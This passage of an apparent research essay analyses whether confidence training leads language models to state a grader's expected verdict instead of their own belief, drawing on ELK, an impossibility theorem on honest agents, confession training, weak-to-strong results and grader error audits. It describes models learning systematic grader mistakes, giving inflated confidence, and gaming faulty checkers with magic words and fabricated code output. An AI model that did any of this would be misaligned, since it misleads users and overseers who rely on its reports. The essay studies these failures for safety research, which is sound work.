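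Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that have no Lean proof.

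Such a model could learn from graders' verdicts to state a confidence with each manuscript. Where a Lean proof exists, Lean can be the grader, and it rejects an invalid step however persuasive the surrounding prose is. The confidence that maximizes expected reward is then close to the model's own probability that the formal proof is sound.

When there is no Lean proof, the grader is a reader who accepts the argument if they find no error in it. Suppose the model thinks an argument has a 30% chance of being sound, because one step in a long calculation is doubtful. Suppose also that readers miss such errors 80% of the time and wrongly reject sound arguments 5% of the time. The model then scores best by stating a confidence of nearly 85%, which is the chance that the reader accepts the argument, but a user would take that number as an endorsement.

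These numbers are invented, and the sign error is no evidence that OpenAI's model knew better. It may have been as mistaken as the first readers, in which case a direct translator would have endorsed the paper too. But a model's knowledge should become more valuable as models improve. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system always guesses right if its observations determine the answer. Its honest answers would then be true, even on questions that no available grader can check.

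A machine check applies only to the text the machine has read. In September OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Confidence trained on Lean's verdicts would be about the code, but a reader could mistake it for confidence in the paper's argument, which Lean had not checked.

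The same question arises even where every result has a Lean proof. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then formalized each argument. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the manuscript claims to prove. Accepting only results with a Lean proof would not help either. It would repeat the fault of exact match on a larger scale, because it would reject more than half of the main results in the October release, most of which may well be right.

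### Where the two problems differ

ELK concerns questions about something "out there" in the world, as Christiano and colleagues put it, while confidence training concerns questions about the model's own answer. This makes little difference for plain factual answers, because asking whether "French" is correct amounts to asking whether Jacques Sernas was French. For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be no such fact to ask about instead.

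The word "correct" can also mean "marked as correct". Damani and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that its answer would be checked for an exact match, so a model that stated low confidence in "French" for that reason would have interpreted the question reasonably. This makes it harder to call the model dishonest, but a user who has never heard of the grader would still be misled, because they would take the number as the chance that Sernas was French.

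Another difference is that in confidence training, the same network both answers and reports its confidence. In ELK's vault example, the predictor may represent the world in terms so unlike the owner's that translation is the hardest part of the problem. A language model already works in the words of the question, so a direct translator has less to translate, and ELK is harder in that respect.

But the simulator's work is also easier, because a network that has learned from human writing has learned what people believe and how they judge answers. Christiano and colleagues expect a reporter trained jointly with a predictor to reuse the predictor's knowledge of people almost inevitably, and they doubt that this sharing makes honest reporting easier to obtain. The vault also needs a separate search procedure to find plans that score well, whereas a language model trained on answers and confidence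 together searches for high-scoring answers itself. On balance, the single network strengthens the argument, because the model has p and can work out q, but only q affects its reward.

A stated confidence also differs from the vault reporter's answer because it is a probability. If the reporter answers that the diamond is there and it is gone, the reporter was wrong, but one false answer does not refute a stated confidence of 95%. Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask whether a reporter that gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened did worse than one that gave it 90%. They expect to avoid it by drawing many samples from the predictor.

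To catch a grader simulator in a language model, an investigator needs many answers with similar stated confidence and a better grader than the one used in training. This makes a grader simulator harder to catch than a human simulator that gives flat answers, which makes the practical problem worse. It also means that small gaps between stated and believed confidence prove little. One of the criteria in the ELK report is that the given answer and the better one must differ by much more than the uncertainty about the quantity in question. The gap in the Great Wall answer, with 95% stated and 2% believed, clearly meets this criterion. The shift from 90% to 73% caused by a grader with constant error rates probably does not.

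Friedl and colleagues find two main differences between ELK and proper scoring rules, which might seem to give probabilities a compensating advantage because they are designed to make forecasters state what they believe. The rules apply to whole sets of probabilities, while ELK, as they define it, requires a single assertion, the system's best guess. A scoring rule also works by rewarding the forecaster, while ELK aims for a system that answers honestly without a reward.

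Confidence training resembles forecasting in the form of its report, but it resembles ELK in its purpose, because the reward stops when training ends and the user then depends on whatever habit the model has formed. The theorem about scoring rules applies only during training.

The argument is weakest where the grader has information that the model lacks. The predictor has everything the vault's owner sees, so a reporter can work out exactly what the owner would conclude. A model cannot work out the grader's verdict this way if it has never seen the answer key. Much of the material for confidence training so far consists of trivia and examination questions with good keys, and for these the model has to rely on its knowledge of the subject.

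Christiano and colleagues considered giving their labeller a similar advantage. A trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what had really happened. A reporter that simulated an onlooker would get these cases wrong, but one that reasoned more thoroughly with human concepts could still pass. For instance, it could check each of a hundred software weaknesses that a person could have exploited. It would match the operator's labels in training but later miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

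Answer keys have the same limit. A model can match them by working out what a careful expert would have written, and this serves users well as long as careful experts are right. The grader's extra information therefore weakens the argument only for questions that the writers of the key could settle.

Finally, people disagree about whether a language model knows anything, and if it doesn't, p has no clear meaning. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. On some accounts a belief is an internal representation, so a model could represent the truth about the Great Wall while stating the grader's view. Other accounts define belief in terms of behaviour, so a model that affirmed the misconception in every context would arguably believe it and have no latent knowledge of the truth to elicit.

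Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge either. One sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact and helps the model do its original task better. A language model might meet this condition if some internal feature tracked what astronauts can really see and helped the model predict the text of a spaceflight textbook.

The dispute weakens the claim that the model is concealing something, but it doesn't affect the calculation of which confidence earns the most reward, because q requires only that the model can predict verdicts. A 95% confidence attached to false answers misleads the user whether or not anything inside the model counts as knowledge.

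### Raters whose task is to predict judgements

Some models are explicitly meant to predict verdicts. Developers use language models as automatic raters, or autoraters, which compare two responses and pick the better one, often to supply the signal for training another model. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object to the usual practice of training these raters on single labels. Qualified people disagree about responses not only through carelessness but also because they define the problem differently or apply different values. A rater that learns to name the majority's choice cannot show whether the vote was close or unanimous. Li and colleagues therefore train their rater to state the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B to response A.

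In one version of their training, Li and colleagues use the Brier reward with a single annotator's preference as the label. The model's expected reward is highest when it states the share of annotators who prefer B. They trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on 50,000 pairs of responses with one label each, then compared its stated probabilities with the shares among ten annotations per pair. The mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned before stating a probability. Supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, the same total number of labels, reduced the error only to 0.097.

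No dishonesty arises here, because the reward scores the same event that the user asks about. What annotators prefer is a fact about their verdicts, so p and q are the same number, and the direct translator and the grader simulator give the same report. A rater whose own knowledge favours A can state 80% for B without misleading anyone, just as a pollster can forecast victory for a party he votes against. Friedl and colleagues make the related point that a question can be read as a request for a best guess, a probability or an expected value, and that what counts as an honest answer depends on the reading.

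The gap can reopen if users think the number measures something else. In these experiments, Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, supplied the labels, each time in a randomly chosen persona, so the trained rater forecasts Gemini's choices in those personas rather than people's choices. How well those forecasts match human preferences is a separate question. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons with human annotations, the trained Gemma model agreed with people only 73% of the time, though that was better than GPT-4.

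The rater also writes its number in a field labelled as the probability that B is "better". That may mean the same thing as "preferred" when the rater compares two poems, but not always when it compares two computer programs. If one program has a fault that most annotators overlook, 80% could be an accurate forecast of their preference but a poor indication of which program works.

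## Which reporter the training selects

A model that can work out both p and q could learn to report either one. Training favours whichever scores better on the graded answers. The grader simulator scores better if the training grades contain systematic errors. If they contain none, the two reporters tie, and the outcome depends on which kind of solution the learner tends to find.

### When the grader makes systematic errors

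Suppose 4% of the items in a training set resemble the Great Wall answer, to which the model gives a 2% chance of being true (p) and a 95% chance of being accepted (q). On the other 96%, p and q are equal. Stating p instead of q then raises the expected Brier penalty by about 0.86 on each misconception, as before, and by nothing on the other items, which averages to about 0.035 per item over the whole set.

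The average looks small, but it comes entirely from a few items that the model can recognize, and no other item has the opposite effect. A model that began as a direct translator would only have to learn an exception for false answers that most people believe. It could fit the training set equally well by memorizing particular misconceptions or by learning to recognize popular beliefs in general. Memorizing would do little harm outside the training set, but a model that learned to recognize popular beliefs would also apply the exception to misconceptions that no grader ever marked.

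The calculation assumes that the simulator predicts verdicts perfectly. A real simulator would make errors, and if its estimates of q have a mean squared error of s², its average loss rises by s². It then beats the direct translator only if s² is below 0.035, a typical error of less than 19 percentage points. A model with larger errors does better to state p, which favours honesty, at least for models that understand their graders poorly. However, a model can also mix the two policies, predicting the verdict where that is easy and stating p elsewhere. Popular misconceptions are among the easy cases because they are common in human text.

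*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a more general reason why errors favour the simulator. In its example, an AI system has to learn what a strawberry is. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of the system's camera, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The press is the last event in a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm to the pedestal, and then to what the second person sees and believes.

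Real strawberries normally lead to button presses, so a concept from late in this chain already reflects what came earlier, as well as later events that an earlier concept leaves out. For example, if the second person slips on a banana peel on the control room floor and presses the button for a scarf, the label is explained by the peel and not by any fact about strawberries. The most accurate predictor of the labels is therefore "whatever makes the button be pressed". In confidence training, the truth of the answer comes early in the chain and the grader's verdict comes last. The probability that the grader will mark the answer correct therefore takes into account both the truth and the grader, whereas the probability that the answer is true leaves the grader out.

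Yudkowsky expects the problem to get harder as the system becomes more capable. A weak system may learn only about strawberries, and may switch to the better-fitting concept later, when it understands the person at the button. He also doubts that forbidding the system to model that person would work, because a sufficiently complicated description of the object on the pedestal could contain an implicit model of what makes people call it a strawberry. Still, he thinks the problem may be manageable in machine learning, for instance by capping the concept's complexity once the system has learned it well enough.

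Christiano and colleagues cite this essay and agree that a human simulator can copy any systematic error and so reach a lower loss. They still set label errors aside because of what they call the margin of error. If a training method favours the honest reporter enough to learn it from perfect data, it should still learn it when a small enough share of the labels are bad. Until somebody finds such a method, nobody can say how large that share can be or whether bad labels are a serious obstacle, and clean labels alone would not produce an honest reporter. They also think developers have many promising ways to remove or tolerate bad labels.

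The margin could be narrow, according to a rough calculation that assumes training picks the reporter with the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to specify the reporter and the bits needed to record the verdicts given its predictions. Each misconception then adds about 5.1 more bits to the direct translator's total than to the simulator's. Kapoor and colleagues used 20,000 graded examples. If 4% of a set that size are misconceptions, those 800 items add about 4,100 bits, which is roughly 500 bytes, or one short paragraph of text. Training picks the simulator if the model can represent its grader's mistakes in less than that. "The grader accepts what most people believe" is much shorter, provided that the model already represents what most people believe.

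Neural networks do not literally minimize such a sum, but the calculation illustrates a general relation. A lean towards honesty counts only once, while every bad label counts separately, so the margin narrows as the training set grows. Christiano and colleagues describe the same relation. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, but if they want a billion examples without a single error, the rate has to be about one in a billion.

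Confidence training with current graders is far from these rates. Exact match rejected about two in five of the correct answers that Feng and colleagues checked, and a model could probably learn to predict some of those rejections. So for this kind of training, label errors deserve the emphasis Yudkowsky gives them. The margin of error matters more to a developer who trains only on questions with carefully checked answers, but that developer still has to ask which reporter the learner tends toward.

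### When the grader makes no errors

If p and q are equal on every training item, the two reporters get the same score under any scoring rule, as the vault's reporters did on the easy cases. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The network's design, its starting point, the optimization method and any penalties that developers add affect this bias.

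One argument for expecting the direct translator is that reporting the truth is simpler than predicting the grader. To predict a well-informed grader, a model has to work out whether the answer is true and whether the grader will misjudge it. A direct translator needs only the first step. If the grader makes no mistakes in training, modeling its mistakes doesn't improve the training score, so a learner that prefers simple solutions should leave that step out.

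This argument depends on the grader's verdicts being accurate. In the Moon example, predicting the grader requires only a sense of how familiar the answer is. On easy, correctly graded questions, familiar answers are mostly true. A reporter that had learned "people would agree with this" might therefore do about as well on those questions as one that had learned "this is true", without working out the truth.

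Pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of human text, also makes the simulator easy to learn, because the model already has the knowledge of people that a simulator needs. Much less of that text requires the model to report its own conclusions when they conflict with what a writer would say. Christiano and colleagues' argument does not depend on this advantage, because a reporter that could not reuse the predictor's knowledge of people might still learn to model people on its own.

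The direct translator can also reuse existing machinery if the model already represents whether statements are true. Training then only has to connect the stated confidence to one of two features, either what is true or what people accept, and which is easier probably varies with the subject. In arithmetic, where a model can calculate and people agree on the results, truth seems likely to be the simpler feature. On subjects where most text repeats received opinion, a feature for what people accept may be easier to find.

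Developers could try to favour the direct translator by penalizing complicated or slow reporters. Christiano and colleagues examine both penalties in the vault example. A penalty on complexity might help, because a human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, even to answer one question, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the translator's size can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. In their Game of Life example, a definition that lists an object's cells grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules people use to describe the object's behaviour grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler for large enough objects. They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already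 made, while the simulator has to make a human's inferences afresh. But if the training questions require only easy human inferences, making them takes little computation however large the predictor becomes, and the simulator can again be faster. They leave open whether hard enough training questions could preserve the translator's advantage.

Another of their examples shows how a preference for speed can go wrong. A robber tampers with the vault's camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will steal the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will succeed, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter under pressure to answer early can answer "safe" at once. Similarly, a model may be able to predict from the structure and style of a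 long mathematical argument that readers will find it convincing, well before the model has checked the steps.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues proved as a theorem that the two reporters tie. They state it using causal influence diagrams, which are charts of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Most of the variables are facts about the world, one is the system's decision, and one is its score. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the system can observe that variable before it answers.

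In the main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it. They cannot reward an answer for matching something they cannot observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

The diagrams also represent changes in circumstances, such as reports starting to arrive from a hotter country. In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to each such change. It is robustly capable if its way of answering always earns the highest possible expected score. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, while the score still depends on the true wind, measured at another station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from its general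 expectations. The definition does not require an agent to have plans of its own, so it also covers a model that only answers questions.

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams. One represents the world as it is and determines whether an answer is truthful, while the other represents the agent's beliefs and determines whether the answer is honest. A referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful.

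Enough capability removes this kind of mistake. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, co-authors of the new paper, shows that a robustly capable agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. As the agent's scores approach the best possible under every change to that environment, its probabilities approach the real ones. Once a system is capable enough, it gives the true answer more than half of its probability whenever its observations settle the question, so it guesses right.

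The next addition to the diagram is an evaluator, who corresponds to the grader. The evaluator guesses the answer, and the agent scores 1 for giving the same answer and 0 for any other. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, for at least one question in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator thinks. In that case, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Because the score rewards agreement with the evaluator, an optimal agent gives the answer it expects from the evaluator, even though its accurate model of the world leads it to believe a different one. This is the same incentive as in the 4% example, with single guesses in place of probabilities.

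The impossibility theorem assumes an evaluator who is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside training. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The table gives the scores of the honest agent and of an agent that simulates the evaluator, assuming that the observations determine the answer.

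| Situation | Agent | Score for truth | Score for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Honest agent | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Evaluation simulator | 1 | 1 |
| Later, when the evaluator is wrong | Honest agent | 1 | 0 |
| Later, when the evaluator is wrong | Evaluation simulator | 0 | 1 |

In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best whether the goal is to agree with the evaluator or to tell the truth. An agent that always aims for agreement therefore has a perfect training record, even when judged by truth. A training method that could produce any agent with a perfect record could produce this one. The failure shows up only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

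The theorem applies only to methods that are "indifferent". A method that always settled on the honest agent because of some tendency in the network would not be indifferent if the developers knew of that tendency. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no method based on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty. The proof supports this only where the developers have no other grounds for expecting one agent rather than another. It does establish that a perfect training record cannot provide those grounds.

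The theorem also does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It would hold whether half of all training runs produced a simulator or only one in a billion did. It does not rule out methods that look inside the model, since two agents that give identical answers may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest that research on models' internal workings could supply better feedback. Their framework also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that occupies much of the ELK report. Relaxing that assumption would probably make honesty harder to obtain.

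Both theorems concern single best guesses, not stated probabilities. The idea of the proof carries over to confidence training. If p and q agree on every training item, no score can separate the reporters, and their answers first differ on the first item where p and q differ. But exact agreement is harder to achieve with probabilities. If a grader reverses its verdict at random on one item in ten, the more likely truth still matches the more likely verdict, so these mistakes are not learnable in the sense of the theorem. They still move q away from p, as the scattered wrong keys did in the earlier example, so in confidence training even random errors slightly favour the simulator.

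### An honest character already in the model

These arguments treat both reporters as if training built them from scratch, but a language model has already learned in pretraining to write as many characters, including careful experts, flatterers, liars and people who sincerely want to help. On one view, later training mainly makes these characters more or less prominent. If thousands of rewards strengthen an honest character, a few that favour a flatterer should not displace it. Models trained on human ratings do well at many tasks even though the ratings contain plenty of mistakes, which gives this view some support.

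Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend confession training, a method from OpenAI. In a passage quoted on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer, they explain that the model produces a second output, the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line", except that the model keeps its reward for the original answer even if it admits to misconduct. They hypothesize that models will learn to make maximally honest confessions. Letting the model keep its reward removes one motive for lying, but something still has to judge whether a confession is honest. If that judge would overlook a fault, a confession that omits it can score as well as a complete one. If the judge might also mistake a true but complicated admission for an error, omitting the fault can score even better.

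The appeal to an honest character works against noise but much less well against bias. No rival character can predict random errors, so none gains from them consistently. But a simulator of the grader can predict systematic errors. It is rewarded wherever an honest report would be, and also on the grader's misconceptions, where an honest report is not. More training of the same kind therefore widens the simulator's lead instead of averaging it out.

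Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how fast this could happen if we treat the two characters as rival hypotheses about the grader's verdicts. Each time the grader accepts a misconception, the odds shift towards the simulator by a factor of 0.95/0.02, or about 48. Two such verdicts outweigh prior odds of a thousand to one in favour of the honest character, and four outweigh a million to one. At a rate of 4%, a model would see about four misconceptions in every hundred items. A rejection would shift the odds back by a factor of about 20, but the grader rejects only one misconception in twenty.

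Actual training does not follow Bayes' rule, and the difference may help the honest character. In reinforcement learning, rewards can only strengthen outputs that the model produces. If the model never states high confidence in an answer it believes is false, rewards cannot make it do so more often. This seems to be the best reason to think an honest disposition could last. The reason should be strongest when the honest and dishonest reports are far apart, as with a flat "yes" or "no".

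A numerical confidence has less of this protection because it can move in small steps. When the chance of acceptance is 95%, raising the stated confidence from 2% to 5% improves the expected Brier score by about 0.055, and raising it from 5% to 10% improves the score by almost 0.09 more. Ordinary variation in the model's outputs could be enough to start the increase. Supervised training doesn't need that variation, because its loss compares the predicted probability directly with the verdict.

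Training is more likely to produce an honest character when the training set contains no systematic errors. Honest reporting and predicting the grader then score equally well, so a tendency toward honesty learned in pretraining could determine which one the model adopts. But the honest speakers in human text were people, and they reported what people believe. A model that imitates them might state what a sincere and well-informed person would think. That would be enough to correct the Great Wall answer, but it would not reveal a flaw in a proof that the model has noticed and every human reader would miss.

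## Whether trained models copy their supervisors' mistakes

A grader simulator's advantage over an honest reporter depends on how often graders err and whether the model can learn the pattern in their errors. Researchers have recently measured both in some detail, mostly because the same graders supply the rewards for training models to reason.

### How often graders are wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders. On average, programs that compare a final answer with a key reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the key's. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten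 answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

Test programs often accept wrong solutions because a handful of tests cannot cover every fault. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of repairs to real software. According to the same survey, an attacker with repeated attempts found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems, a little over a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Answer keys written by specialists have faults too. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed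 errors in 42% of the problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while programs with fixed rules reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi give that study's figures for 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

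If these are the error rates a and b in the earlier formula, then q = 0.34 + 0.50p for the model judge. A model rewarded by this judge would earn the most reward by stating 34% confidence in an answer it knew to be wrong and 84% in one it knew to be right. With the rule-based program, the best confidences to state would be 0% and 90%.

### Whether the error rates stay constant

Converting a stated confidence back into a truth probability works only if the grader's error rates are the same everywhere. Statisticians use the same conversion to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare several such corrections for model judges and warn that these judges can make systematic errors.

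*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether the rates carry over from one answering model to another. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. Fiedler estimated 1 − a − b, the coefficient of p in the earlier formula, for each pairing of judge and answering model. A value of 1 means the judge is perfect, and 0 means its verdict carries no information about the truth.

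| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the answering models are small enough to be chance in mathematics, but not in biology. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better with Qwen's. A correction that assumed Mistral Large had the same error rates on both models' answers ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

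The rates may also change during training, because the model producing the answers changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These results come from fixed sets of outputs, and Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet shown the same drift during reinforcement learning for judges with reference answers.

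If the rates depend on the subject, the difficulty of the question and who wrote the answer, no single correction works for all answers, and q can rank two answers differently from p. A model can recognize all three factors.

### Which mistakes a model could predict

Some grading mistakes follow rules so simple that a model would only need to discover them. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A model unsure whether the answer is 12,345 or 12,346 could state 100% confidence in either. Other mistakes depend on the response's wording. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted responses as correct 80.6% of the time when they contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase for reasoning, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

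Rule-based programs also tend to make wrongful rejections in clusters. When a model answers the same question eight times, a program that wrongly rejects one answer is more likely to wrongly reject the others, though the difficulty of the question may partly explain this. A model could use this pattern without understanding the checker, by learning that answers to a certain kind of question usually fail.

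*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence that judges' biases are learnable. Li combined many judges' votes on which of two responses was better, using a set of comparisons with known answers to learn how far to trust each judge. With this method, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the procedure can reverse its vote. On the RewardBench 2 comparisons, combining all 174 judges gave a logarithmic loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. However, Li's procedure learned from known answers, while a model in confidence training sees only verdicts and would have to detect the bias by comparing them with its existing knowledge.

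An isolated slip in an answer key is harder to predict. A model that solves a FrontierMath problem correctly has no obvious way to guess that the author of the key dropped a minus sign. It may be better at predicting a common mistake, since its training text will contain the same mistake.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

A model can learn its supervisor's mistakes, but it won't necessarily do so. Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one give some grounds for optimism. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began this work in 2023, calling it weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model only on a weaker model's predictions, then tested it against the true answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the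 performance gap between them. The student was trained to fit the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, but didn't simply reproduce them.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. An artificial test helps explain this. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. In another, the errors were random. The students largely copied the reproducible errors and largely ignored the random ones.

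The result is therefore less reassuring for confidence training than it first looks. A strong model has had little reason to learn how a much smaller model misreads a sentence, but it has learned a lot about what people believe. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their experiments might understate how much future models will copy their supervisors' mistakes.

Later theory points the same way. One result, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates and extends, bounds the student's error:

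student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction term. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12 plus ε. If the student reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Analyses of this kind often assume that the student can represent the truth.

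Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study which of a teacher's errors the student inherits, using linear learners and squared error. The student inherits in full any error that follows a pattern it can represent and filters out the rest, a result that is exact in their main case. The size of the teacher's errors is therefore a poor guide to the student's. In two cases they construct, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

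In another example, two different sets of correct labels are compatible with the same inputs, teachers and trained students. Under one set, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and under the other it is 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to supply at least a few correct labels.

The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which isn't linear, but it is still quite a good guide to which grading errors the model will copy. A large language model can represent "most people believe this", so it should copy a misinformed grader's approval of the Great Wall answer. It should mostly filter out typing errors in the answer key.

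Several explanations of the 2023 result also depend on the student learning its labels imperfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists heavier regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, and early stopping, which ends training before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors. Neither gives the student a lasting tendency toward true answers, and a developer who trains longer to improve calibration against the grader would weaken the protection that early stopping provides.

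*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a more hopeful view, common in this field, that the strong model already has good representations of the task and the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the model knows. Burns and colleagues had tried to encourage this by adding a term to the loss that strengthens the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. But if the model starts out predicting whether people will approve of an answer, rather than whether the answer is true, the added term strengthens its confidence in those predictions instead.

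Results on biased teachers are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own framework, that training on a biased teacher's labels does not converge on the true function. Mixing those labels with other biased data generally doesn't help either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most earlier theory assumes clean data, whereas real teachers and data often share a bias, such as one tied to demographic groups. It proposes retraining the student on the items where the student is most confident. That selection would favour the wrong items if the student's confidence already follows its grader.

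### Reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker

The teacher in weak-to-strong experiments labels a fixed set of inputs, but in reinforcement learning the checker grades outputs that the model produces. The model can therefore also learn to produce outputs that the checker grades incorrectly.

Models tolerate surprisingly many random mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Theory predicts this, because random mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − b, here 0.2, without reversing its direction. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

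A model trained on noisy rewards can give good answers and still state poorly calibrated confidence. If 40% of the rewards are reversed at random, an answer with probability p of being correct has probability q = 0.4 + 0.2p of being marked correct. The model would then do best to state 60% confidence when it is certain its answer is right and 40% when it is certain its answer is wrong. Noise that lowers the answers' score by only four points would therefore shrink the range of stated confidence to a fifth of its full width.

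*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random checker errors with patterned ones. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and track both the reward from the faulty checker and the model's true accuracy.

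| Fault in the checker | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Rose more slowly, to a similar level, after the model gave up the mark |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalled below the level reached with a perfect checker |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
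| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. (The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's report of the study.) The models fitted their solutions to the magic word. With "Certainly" they added a cheerful opening to reasoning that was mostly sound. With "python" they wrote code and then made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model made up an output of −33.054 and gave that as its answer.

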